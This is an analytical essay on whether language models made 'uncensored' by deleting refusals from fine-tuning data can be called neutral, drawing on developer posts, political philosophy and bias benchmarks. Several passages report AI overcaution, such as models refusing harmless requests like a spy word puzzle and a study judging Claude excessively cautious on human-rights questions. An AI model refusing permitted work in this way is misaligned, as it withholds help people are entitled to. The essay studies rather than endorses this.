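# Can a Language Model Be Aligned Neutrally? Refusal Removal, Inherited Values and the Meaning of Neutrality

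## The claim that leaving out refusals makes a model neutral

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most companies also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Since 2023, a number of smaller developers have instead removed examples of refusals from the data they train on. They start with open-weight models, whose internal numbers (the weights) anyone can download and retrain. At first they called the results "uncensored" or "unaligned". From 2024 one of them, the American company Nous Research, also used the phrase "neutrally aligned". Alignment means fitting a model's behaviour to some set of values or wishes, so the phrase implies that a developer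 can do this without taking a side. Whether that is possible depends on what each stage of training adds to a model.

### How developers make an assistant

The stages are easiest to follow with one request in hand: "Write a debate speech in favour of legalising all drugs."

Developers first create a base model through pretraining, in which they run the model over a huge corpus of text and adjust its weights to make the text that actually came next in each passage more probable. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024), from Nous Research, notes that one base model may learn to write news articles, 1990s web code and impassioned forum posts about fictional romances, and that the average user often finds such a model hard to control. Pretraining does not mark any text as an instruction to follow. Given the request about drugs, a base model may write the speech, but it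 may also continue with a list of other debate motions or an irritated forum member's reply, because its corpus contains documents of all these kinds.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects requests paired with the answers the model should give, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. One pair might match the drugs request with a competent speech. After enough pairs, the model also answers new requests with a length, tone and degree of caution similar to those of the examples. SFT uses much less text than pretraining. The SFT dataset for Hermes 3 had about 390 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the 270 million in the answers counted towards the training objective.

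Many developers then add preference optimisation. Suppose the model writes two speeches on legalising drugs, and a person or another model rates them. If the higher-rated speech ends with a warning about addiction, training makes speeches like it more likely and speeches like the other less likely. Some developers skip this stage. Teknium and colleagues tried one algorithm for it, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They saw a moderate benefit on benchmarks for their smallest model and a negligible one for the larger models, which they released after SFT alone. Post-training for such a model uses only the fine-tuning pairs, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on which pairs the developer keeps.

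Whoever operates the finished assistant can also give it a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets how the model should interpret everything after it, without changing the model's weights. A school debating club could use it to ask for speeches suitable for fourteen-year-olds, and a drug clinic could use it to stop the model from discussing the subject.

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, such as "I can't help promote illegal drug use." A model can learn to refuse from SFT pairs in which the answer is a refusal or from raters who prefer refusals, and an operator can instruct the model to refuse in the system prompt. Refusal filtering deletes refusals, and often moralising answers, from the fine-tuning data, so it changes only the SFT pairs. Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that models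 that never refuse became more accessible and more popular in the months before May 2026.

### Hartford's diagnosis and remedy

The case for refusal filtering goes back to *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 blog post in which the developer Eric Hartford explained why open models refused requests. Their makers fine-tuned a base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, on instruction data that they had typically obtained by asking ChatGPT questions. Training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, is known as distillation. OpenAI had aligned ChatGPT, the teacher in this case, so its answers included refusals, evasions and, in Hartford's view, bias. The new model learned all of these, "like a big brother teaching little brother". Outsiders could not examine OpenAI's reasons, but Hartford described the outcome as in line with American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive slant,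 and linked to a Brookings commentary and several news articles in support.

One of Hartford's examples comes from the training data for WizardLM, an open chat model of the time. The user sets a word puzzle, asking the model to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer the model was meant to imitate includes the words "I cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage."

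Hartford's remedy was to remove as many refusals and biased answers from the dataset as possible, then train the model on the rest in the same way as its original developers had. To filter the dataset, Hartford adapted a script that other people had written for Vicuna, another open model.

Refusals have a recognisable form, so two people sorting the same dataset would mostly agree on which answers decline. Biased answers are harder to identify because bias can only be judged against a baseline for what an unbiased answer would look like, and Hartford proposes none. The post also doesn't test the finished model for bias. Its one demonstration concerns compliance and uses a single prompt, a request for a string of obscene insults. ChatGPT declined it, and Hartford tells readers that they will find the retrained WizardLM "much more compliant".

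### Four reasons for wanting such a model

Hartford writes that "American popular culture isn't the only culture" and argues that every country deserves its own model, as does every faction within a country, such as Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Hartford adds that there is no one correct alignment, and that even if there were, it need not be OpenAI's. This is a reasonable complaint about a single company setting the defaults for everyone, and it supports building many models with openly different values. A Christian model and a Muslim model would both be deliberately partial. The argument gives no reason to call a model impartial because it has stopped refusing.

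Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist whose characters torture and murder needs a model that will write those scenes, and Hartford points to *Game of Thrones* as the sort of book an aligned model may decline to help with. Erotic role-play is legal. Being curious about how a bomb works is different from building one. This argument is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the harmless requests a model turns down, and the spy puzzle is a typical example. It shows that some models refuse too much, but a model that refuses less may still lean one way in what it writes.

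Hartford also argues from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. This argument is about who has authority over a machine, and it would apply equally to a machine with a strong slant, as long as the slant never stopped it from obeying. Whether obedience is itself a form of neutrality is a separate question.

The remaining argument is about construction. Someone who wants to add an alignment of their own choosing needs a model that follows instructions and has no alignment yet, or there is nothing clean to build on. Quixi AI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, the page that accompanies one of the models Hartford announced in the post, puts the aim in similar terms: with the moralising answers gone from the data, alignment "of any sort" can go in separately later. (Quixi AI is the present name of Cognitive Computations,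 the group that Hartford founded. Quixi AI still lists "unalignment" among its interests.)

The filtering has to achieve far more for this last argument to hold than for the others. The novelist and the computer owner get what they want from any model that complies, whatever else it has learned, but the builder needs one that is actually unaligned. Otherwise, the builder is adding the new alignment on top of what remains of an old one, and may not know what that is.

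### What Hartford conceded

Hartford proposed that uncensored models exist alongside aligned public services, for people who run models themselves and accept responsibility for what they do with the output. In the post, Hartford described OpenAI's alignment as "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and treated it as beyond argument that a popular public service should resist giving instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine. Alignment also helps protect the company that runs the service from political, legal and public-relations problems.

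Cognitive Computations made a more damaging concession in the model card (the descriptive page developers publish with a model) for a later model, *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*. The group says it filtered the dataset to reduce "refusals, avoidance, and bias", but that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs", so there is no such thing as a "truly uncensored" model. It promises only that this model will comply more readily than the original.

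"Beliefs" is a loose word for tendencies in the text a model produces, but the concession is hard to dismiss. The base model, LLaMA, was shaped by pretraining, and deleting fine-tuning data does not change that pretraining. By Cognitive Computations' own account, then, the builder gets a foundation with fewer refusals, not an unaligned one.

### From "uncensored" to "neutrally aligned"

Developers of models trained without refusals at first described their work only as removal. Hartford and Fernandes wrote in the model card for *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, part of Hartford's Dolphin series: "I have filtered the dataset to remove alignment and bias."

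In August 2024, Teknium and colleagues at Nous Research introduced Hermes 3, a set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, as "neutrally-aligned". Their data cleaning removed refusals, along with badly formatted answers and conversations with missing turns. They don't define "neutrally-aligned", but they come closest when they write that the training data encourages the model to follow prompts "exactly and neutrally", unlike commercial models that "may refuse instructions on moral grounds". Neutrality in this sense describes how the model follows instructions, not which opinions it expresses when the prompt doesn't specify any.

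They also argue, as Hartford had not, that a language model has very little agency of its own and gets what it has from the systems people build around it, so guardrails belong in those systems. In their view, guardrails inside the model cut off lines of thought in advance: "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." This is a serious position on where to put safety measures, but accepting it does not settle whether Hermes 3 is neutral. Besides leaving out refusals, they included a category of data named "Steering and Alignment", about 10 million tokens or 2.5% of the total, whose contents they do not describe.

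Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier*, a blog post on the same model for the general public, keeps the older word and describes Hermes 3 as "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". It also repeats the sentence about training data nearly word for word, but replaces "neutrally", so that the model follows prompts "exactly and in an adaptive manner". If the company considered the two terms interchangeable, it meant little more by neutrality than a readiness to do what the prompt directs.

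Hermes 4 followed in August 2025, and Nous Research described it as both neutral and aligned to the user. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) again referred to "neutrally-aligned generalist models". The company's announcement called the models "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", and placed them in a line of "user-aligned" models. The card for the smallest version, Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B*, said the company wanted models "able to be aligned to your values" and cited as evidence the score on RefusalBench, the company's own test of how often a model declines. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a model aligned to a particular user's values favors those values. It can be called neutral only in the sense that it would do the same for the next user. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just launched an API* also reported that the company's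 models had some guardrails against harmful outputs despite the "unrestricted" marketing.

### What the two projects say in 2026

Nous Research continued to use the phrase "neutrally aligned" after Hermes 4. Its undated post *Introducing Hermes 4.3* offers a "neutrally-aligned model to everyone" and again cites RefusalBench as a sign that the model is "aligned to the user's values". Hermes 4.3 starts from Seed-OSS, a base model from the Chinese company ByteDance, while the smallest Hermes 4 started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the others from Llama 3.1. Nous has therefore used the same label for models built from three different model families.

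In an earlier mission statement, Nous Research promised "unbiased training" and the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models. By November 2026, its home page gave the mission as "open access to intelligence" and did not include the words "neutral" or "uncensored".

That same month Nous Research released a model with an openly stated leaning. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) explains that the company retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values" after observing refusals, deflections and answers framed in the Chinese Communist Party's terms. The company objected that the leading laboratories all share much the same worldview, and wanted developers to keep making models that fit their own. This is Hartford's argument from culture, and it does not appeal to neutrality. A Korean-language account of the release, *Arete-27B* (2026), describes the method as supervised fine-tuning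 on a teacher model's answers, with two passes over about 26 million tokens and no reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. On an English-language test of 803 prompts, the share of answers adopting the Chinese state's account fell from 22% to 0.9%. Nous Research wrote the test and another language model graded it, but the drop is large. A modest set of fine-tuning answers was enough to change the positions a model takes, so it is risky to assume that the answers left after refusal filtering have no such effect.

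Dolphin has kept the label "uncensored" but changed the explanation. In June 2026, the recently updated models on Dolphin's profile included several versions of one named "Venice-Role-Play-Uncensored". But in the undated model card *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury prefer the word "steerable" and tell the owner, "You decide the alignment." They do not call the model neutral. They also advise users to write a system prompt, because without one the model "will act in a default way that might not be what you want".

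The claim of neutrality needs to be tested on that default, but the developers do not say what would count as passing. "Neutral" might mean that they added no values to those of the base model, that the model treats opposed views alike, or that it follows whatever values the user supplies. A model could be neutral in one of these senses and not in the others. Removing refusals leaves the base model's tendencies in place, as Cognitive Computations admitted, along with all the ChatGPT answers that were not refusals. If Hartford was right that ChatGPT's answers carried a political slant, some of that slant may be in the answers that were kept. A model can also adopt a character without being told to. Nous Research found that when Hermes 3 was asked who it was with a blank system prompt, it played a frightened amnesiac in a strange room. Hartford's request for insults and Nous's RefusalBench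 both measure whether a model complies, so neither shows which way it leans when someone asks, with no further instructions, whether all drugs should be legal.

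## What neutrality could mean for a language model

Political philosophers have long asked how a state could be neutral between its citizens' ideas of how to live. A chat assistant doesn't have a state's power to coerce people, but it also deals with people who disagree, and the philosophers' distinctions help separate the things a developer might mean by a neutral model.

### Neutral aims, effects and treatment

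The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A procedure is neutral if its defenders can justify it without values that only one side accepts. An institution is neutral in aim if its designers do not intend it to favour one outlook, and neutral in effect if every outlook fares equally well under it. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably make the social climate more favourable to some outlooks than others. By these definitions, refusal filtering is at most neutral in aim. Hartford did not intend to make a model favour or oppose drug legalisation, but a developer's intentions do not determine what the model writes about drugs.

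A state adopts a policy with some intention, and the policy has effects. Most writers test a policy's neutrality by either its intention or its effects, but *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) argues that both tests fail. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church only because they expect it to strengthen citizens' respect for the state. Their intention counts as neutral because they have made no judgment about whether the religion is true, yet most people would see an official church as favouritism. The effects test is too strict, because almost no policy passes it. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them.

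Patten therefore applies the test to the policy itself. Under neutrality of treatment, a state's policies must accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum treats them equally, even if one does better. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few residents play cricket to hold a game.

The way a language model handles requests is the counterpart of a policy. Suppose one person asks for a speech in favour of legalising all drugs and another asks for a speech against. An observer can compare the help each person gets without knowing the developer's motives or which speech persuades more listeners, but needs some measure of help. If the evidence on one side is thinner, speeches of equal length may not be equally persuasive, so someone has to decide whether to equalise length or persuasiveness.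 Patten's critics have argued that neutrality of treatment inherits the weaknesses of older versions of neutrality, and the difficulty of choosing a measure might be an example.

States can treat rival views equally in several ways, and these have rough parallels in a model. A state can stay out of the matter, as with the separation of church and state, and a model can decline to give an opinion on any contested issue. A state can provide services that everyone values, such as a fire brigade, and a model can correct anyone's grammar. Or a state can give each group comparable support, such as a skateboard park for some and a swimming pool for others, and a model can write an equally good speech for each side. Refusing can therefore be neutral, provided the model refuses both sides alike.

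Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value that follows from an openly non-neutral one, the fairness of giving people a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. This avoids Thomas Nagel's objection to Rawls, that his supposedly neutral starting point presupposed a liberal, individualistic idea of the good. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988) set out to dispel the related suspicion that such a view is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". For Patten, fairness gives the state a weighty reason to be neutral, but other reasons can outweigh it, and it does not extend to outlooks that would deny others the same opportunity. A developer can likewise choose even-handedness for a nonpartisan or purely commercial purpose without contradiction, as long as it does not present the choice itself as free of values.

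Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, thought that a state could not be neutral between all the ideals its people might adopt. But he also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals on that remark.

### Whether a model can leave the judgment to others

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether an expert can supply facts and leave all the values to other people. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist cannot. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose sample tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings is sound.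 We might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because an error about the vaccine would do much more harm.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A scientist cannot tell from the statement "this vaccine is free of live virus" what the vaccine will be used for. A physician may want it for a child and a veterinarian for a pet monkey, and no single decision to accept or reject the statement can suit them both. Scientists can instead report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each apply their own standard, or make a separate decision for each use.

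Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

The main later reply to Jeffrey comes from Heather Douglas. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she points out that people treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the predictable results of being wrong. Scientists also take risks long before they reach a conclusion. They choose a threshold for statistical significance, and a given test can produce fewer false alarms only by missing more real effects. They also decide how to classify ambiguous data. These choices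 affect the probability that scientists report, and the public cannot revisit them. In a later survey, *Values in Science*, Douglas writes that reporting probabilities may reduce the problem but does not eliminate it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this defeats Jeffrey's argument, but it does show that a bare number can depend on earlier value judgments.

Jeffrey's reply is only partly open to a language model. On a factual question a model can give a probability. It must also either answer or decline, and Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, proved that the best choice depends on costs that the probability does not contain. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −L, and a refusal of a question that has an answer −C. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is at least as good as refusing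 when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

If the penalty is 5 for a wrong answer and 2 for a needless refusal, a model should answer once it is 50% sure. If the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 5 but a needless refusal has none, the model should wait until it is about 83% sure. A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second, on the same evidence. Someone has to choose these penalties, and Lei and colleagues set the one for refusal, C, at 2 in their main experiments. They obtained the penalty for a wrong answer, L, by having language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where failure would matter most and least.

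When C is at least as large as L, the threshold is zero or below, and the model should answer however unsure it is. A model that never declines behaves as if C were at least as large as L for every question. Its developer has set the balance between error and refusal at one extreme, and it is hard to call that making no judgment.

Jeffrey's other suggestion, a separate decision for each use, has a clearer counterpart in language models, because a user or operator can state in the prompt how bad each kind of error would be. Models have not always used this information well. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models and found that telling them the risks improved their results when errors were serious but not when they were minor. It concluded that the models failed to act rationally in either setting. Greater ability does not reliably fix this. Lei and colleagues tested four models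 in 2026 and found that extended reasoning led them to give more correct answers but to refuse fewer of the questions they should have refused.

Jeffrey's method has a further limit when a model is asked a question such as "Should all drugs be legal?" The model could give probabilities that legalisation would raise overdose deaths or reduce the prison population. It would still have to choose which outcomes to list, as Douglas's argument suggests, and the probabilities wouldn't determine how to weigh deaths against liberty. The model could leave that weighing to the reader. This would be one way of treating the sides alike, but a developer would have to choose it.

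### Three conditions on a model's answers

The three readings of neutrality are easier to compare when each is stated as a condition on what a model writes. Asking a model the same question many times and classifying each answer as support, neutral or oppose gives a distribution over the three stances. Let b be the base model's distribution and m the finished assistant's.

Non-interference requires m(stance) = b(stance) for every stance and every contested question. Any difference is a value that post-training has added. The condition is precise once b is known, but b is hard to measure because a base model may not answer a question at all. A developer has to choose a format that gets it to answer, such as an interview transcript, and a different format may produce a different b.

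Even-handedness requires a model to treat the two sides interchangeably. For an open question, this means m(support) = m(oppose). For a pair of requests, one for each side, the model must give the same help with both. Anthropic tests this second form by having another model grade matched pairs. Many quite different models would pass, including one that supports and opposes drug legalisation equally often, one that always sets out both cases, and one that refuses to discuss drugs with anybody.

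Deference requires the answer to follow the values that the user or operator supplies. If the supplied stance is v, then m(v) = 1. The condition doesn't constrain the answer when nobody supplies a stance, as is the case with many ordinary questions.

### Four targets for one question

Suppose a base model's answers about legalising all drugs are 50% support, 20% neutral and 30% oppose, while the public splits 35% support, 15% neutral and 50% oppose. Suppose also that the user has told the model they oppose legalisation. Besides the three readings, the developer could try to match the public, using an opinion survey as the baseline instead of the model.

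| Target | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support minus oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | 50% | 20% | 30% | +20 |
| Equal treatment, with the neutral share unchanged | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Matching the public | 35% | 15% | 50% | −15 |
| Deference to this user | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |

No model can meet all four, and whether a given model counts as biased depends on which row the auditor uses. Three auditors could agree about every answer given by the model that splits 40/20/40 and still disagree about whether it is biased. One who wants equal shares finds no bias. One who compares it with the base model finds that post-training has moved the balance 20 points towards opposition. One who compares it with the public finds it 15 points too favourable to legalisation.

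The targets coincide only in special cases. Non-interference and equal treatment agree if the base model already supports and opposes a position equally often. Non-interference matches public opinion if the base model's answers split the same way as the public's, which would require its corpus to represent people in proportion to their numbers or its errors to cancel out. Equal treatment matches public opinion only on questions that divide the public evenly.

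When a model defers to a single user, all its answers take one stance, so deference is consistent with equal treatment only if the user wants a neutral answer. If many users form a fair sample of the public and each receives an answer that matches their own view, the answers as a whole split 35/15/50, as the public does. Yet supporters and opponents of legalisation have each read only their own side. Someone who surveyed the company's total output could not tell this model from one that ignores its users and draws answers at random in the same proportions.

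Equal treatment leaves open how much of the output should be neutral. Shares of 50/0/50 and 0/100/0 both satisfy it, but a person who asks the question once would notice the difference. In the first case, every user receives a one-sided answer chosen by chance, and in the second, every user receives a balanced one.

### Choosing the baseline

Patten defines neutral effects "relative to an appropriate baseline". A model's neutrality needs a baseline too, and stating one makes it possible to measure. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) took the baseline from the model being tested. They had each of 11 models write passages for a position, passages against it and passages in response to a neutral request, on 14 topics and in 16 languages. They turned the passages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and fitted a classifier to separate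 the passages for a position from those against it. The model's neutral point is where its neutral passages fall on the classifier's scale.

This measure gives repeatable averages without anyone deciding which side is left or right, but the neutral point shifts with the prompt and the model. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that point, and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the total variation, 88%, came from differences in phrasing between prompts on the same topic in the same language. A developer that adopted this baseline would have to specify the prompt language and wording for which its model was neutral. The method is also somewhat circular, because a model that writes a mild case for legalisation has its neutral passages measured against that mild case.

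Baselines that come from outside the model carry their own assumptions about what neutrality is. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's AI-written encyclopedia against the human-edited one, used language models as judges and gave them a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's principle of a neutral point of view. When the audit repeated part of the test without the definition, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The judges evidently applied something close to Wikipedia's idea without being given it. That makes the ratings more stable, but the fact that several language models share this idea of neutrality is no reason for people who reject it to trust the ratings.

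An equal split may be a bad baseline for questions of fact. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) points out that a model giving false or fringe accounts equal weight would look more politically neutral but be less honest. The paper also notes that a conservative might expect a neutral model to sometimes put loyalty, patriotism or tradition first, even where a liberal would see some harm in that. If so, the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness already contain a choice of baseline. This supports the claim that developers cannot avoid choosing, but it does not show that every choice is equally slanted, or that a developer cannot treat liberals and conservatives alike on a question where both accept the facts.

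### The case that political neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues make the most developed argument against the idea of neutrality. They define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that it is impossible both in theory and with current techniques.

Fisher and colleagues begin by arguing that neutrality is paradoxical, because it affirms values such as tolerance and civility and so already puts some viewpoints above others. This is a problem for anyone who claims to have no values, and would be one for a developer who used "neutrally aligned" to mean that. It doesn't count against Patten's version, because Patten openly derives neutrality from a value. Fisher and colleagues also concede, when they consider objections, that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that these rest on values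 like tolerance.

They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. This is correct. A model that only ever recommended legalising cannabis would be advocating a policy, even if that policy looked centrist. But the argument concerns the content of an answer. There can be a definite answer to whether a model helps both sides equally, or still answers as its base model did, because these are questions about how its answers relate to a stated baseline.

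Inaction is also political, in their view, because it implicitly favours the stronger side. A country that stays neutral in a war often helps the more powerful state, and a model can likewise help the stronger side when it refuses to tell members of a minority what their legal rights are. This argument is about neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up on. A model that declines to endorse either side of the drugs debate may well leave the current law in place, but it has still treated the two sides alike.

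Their remaining theoretical argument is that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Even for a state, this would show only that we cannot be sure when it has achieved neutrality. The argument is weaker still for a model because, unlike a legislature, a model can be rerun. Testers can send it the same pair of requests a thousand times and compare the results without guessing at anyone's intentions.

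The technical argument is that human bias enters through the training data and the people who rate answers, sometimes by design. This is well founded as a description of current practice, but Fisher and colleagues themselves call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than impossibility. The argument affects the three readings differently. Under non-interference, a slant from pretraining is part of the baseline, so only a slant added afterwards counts as a failure, whereas both count under even-handedness.

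They add that a model's output is partly random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer. In the 40/20/40 model, for example, four answers in five take a side. A developer who cares about the individual reader therefore has a reason to prefer balanced answers to a balanced mixture of one-sided ones. The argument does not rule out a model that gives every reader the case for each side.

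### Unattainable is not the same as incoherent

A goal can be impossible in two ways. Nobody can draw a perfectly straight line by hand, but we know what one would be and can tell which of two attempts is closer. Finding the largest whole number is impossible because the description of such a number contradicts itself, so no number is closer to it than any other in a way that would help someone trying to reach it.

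Fisher and colleagues want developers to approximate neutrality, so neutrality, like the straight line, must have a definition. If their point about the political spectrum meant that it had none, developers would have nothing to approximate. Raz's remark about degrees does not help until someone defines complete neutrality, because the degrees measure distance from it. Each of the conditions set out above defines complete neutrality, and a developer can calculate how far a model falls short.

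The contradiction comes from demanding that a model be neutral in every sense at once. Dai and Xiao compare this to fairness in prediction, where researchers proved that three common definitions can all hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal underlying rates. Each definition can still be used alone. Later work on 18 datasets found many models that nearly met several of the definitions at once when a small disparity was allowed. Dai and Xiao conclude that conflicting measures reflect real differences in what people value, and that researchers should keep all the measures.

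That is good advice for evaluation, and reporting a model's distance from all four targets would be more informative than reporting one score. But the developer still has to choose a target. In the drugs example, a model cannot express support in both 50% and 35% of its answers, and a compromise of 42% would meet neither target.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. In their notation M is a system, x a request and M(x) the response.

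| Technique | Formal definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The response has no content |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The response is related to the question but at least a distance k in meaning from a direct answer y* |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The response includes all m reasonable viewpoints |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The response may have bias i but includes a description of it |
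| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The response stays about the same whatever the information about the user or topic |
| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a system that shares that user's bias |
| System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | The developer publishes a description of the system's bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | The available systems differ enough from one another |

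The list includes refusal as a way to achieve neutrality, whereas Nous Research cites a low refusal rate as evidence that its models are aligned with the user. Each can be right under its own reading of neutrality, because a model that refuses everyone is even-handed but does not defer to its users. Fisher and colleagues add, however, that a model that refuses only one side's political requests becomes biased as a system.

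Several of the definitions are too weak to guarantee what their names suggest. A sermon on personal responsibility in reply to a question about drugs could be far enough from a direct answer to count as avoidance. A model that praised legalisation to every user would satisfy uniform neutrality across users, though Fisher and colleagues accept that such a system may still give biased responses. Reasonable pluralism is closest to what most people would expect of a neutral answer, but it depends on a list of reasonable viewpoints, and Rawls, who supplied the term, left "reasonable" vague.

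The techniques also approximate different things. Reflective neutrality is the same as deference, and it conflicts with uniform neutrality whenever the information about users includes their politics. Neutrality through diversity resembles Hartford's wish for a model for every faction, and describes a market in which no individual model need be neutral. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique for fairness, which they treat as a benchmark of how close a system comes to true neutrality. Reflective neutrality and both forms of transparency fail it, so by their own standard three of the eight techniques are better described as alternatives to neutrality. Transparency can still be valuable, and they suggest a "political nutrition label" that lists a system's leanings, with separate versions for different countries and languages. None of the techniques takes the base model as its reference point,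 so the table leaves out the kind of neutrality that developers of uncensored models say they aim for.

One proposed decision tree shows how to choose a technique for a single request. "Should all drugs be legal?" asks for an opinion on a debated matter that a model can summarise fairly, so the tree leads to reasonable pluralism. "Write a debate speech in favour of legalising all drugs" requires the model to argue one side, so the tree leads to output transparency, which means the model writes the speech and says that it is one-sided. Some questions, such as whether slavery should exist, count as having little or no debate, and the model should answer them directly. Whoever decides which questions are debated and which are settled therefore sets the baseline for neutrality.

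Fisher and colleagues used the tree to test ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all now well behind the leading ones. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its responses and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98.0%. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 92.0% and took a side without saying so in 8.1%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, presented several viewpoints in 69.1% and took an unstated side in 20.8%. The researchers wanted direct answers on statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases, which they considered excessive caution.

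The test shows that models differed in the form of their answers, and that most had learned to survey both sides of a political question. It does not measure whether the surveys were fair, since a response could count as pluralist and still give one side the better arguments. The researchers chose the desired response for each type of question and called the choice subjective. GPT-4o labelled the responses, including its own. When two people checked 15 responses of each type, they agreed with its labels 84% of the time on political opinions but only 50% of the time on human rights, so the evidence of Claude's caution is much less secure than the figures for opinion questions.

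## What deleting refusals does to the training signal

A developer who deletes refusals from the fine-tuning data hopes to change one behaviour and leave the rest of the base model unchanged. Whether that works depends on how supervised fine-tuning uses each prompt-response pair, and on how the model responds to requests that the remaining pairs don't cover.

### The loss before and after filtering

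SFT adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = − average of log m(y | x) over all pairs (x, y) in the data

Here x is a request, y is the answer paired with it, and m(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model writes one token at a time, so log m(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the answers in the dataset become more probable. A request that is not in the dataset does not contribute to the loss.

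Suppose a teacher such as ChatGPT wrote the answers, and let p(y | x) be the probability that it answers x with y. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to bringing m as close as possible to p. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Without a filter, the model therefore learns to refuse the speech about legalising drugs roughly as often as the teacher did.

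Now let R be the set of refusals, and p(R | x) the probability that the teacher refuses x. Deleting the refusals leaves answers with the distribution

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(R | x)) for every y outside R, and 0 for every y in R.

Suppose the teacher refuses to write the speech 60% of the time, writes a balanced essay 30% of the time, and writes the speech 10% of the time. After filtering, 75% of the answers to this request are essays and 25% are speeches. There are still three essays for every speech, because filtering removes only refusals. If the teacher's non-refusals lean one way, the filtered answers to that request lean the same way to the same degree.

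The filter also multiplies each request's weight in the loss by 1 − p(R | x), so the drugs speech keeps 40% of its original weight, and a request that the teacher refuses 99% of the time keeps 1%. A request that the teacher always refused disappears from the training data, so the loss no longer depends on how the model answers it.

### Five pairs out of 905

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them about illegal drugs, and the teacher refused 95 of the drug requests and none of the others. Deleting the refusals leaves 905 pairs, 5 of them about drugs, so the subject's share of the data drops from 10% to about 0.6%. An average training batch of 128 pairs would contain about 13 drug pairs before filtering and fewer than one afterwards.

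The five that remain are a biased sample of the hundred, because they are the requests that the teacher answered. They might be questions about when the United States banned heroin or how to recognise an overdose. None of them shows an assistant answering a request that the teacher would have refused. To teach that directly, a developer would have to write new answers to the 95 refused requests instead of deleting them.

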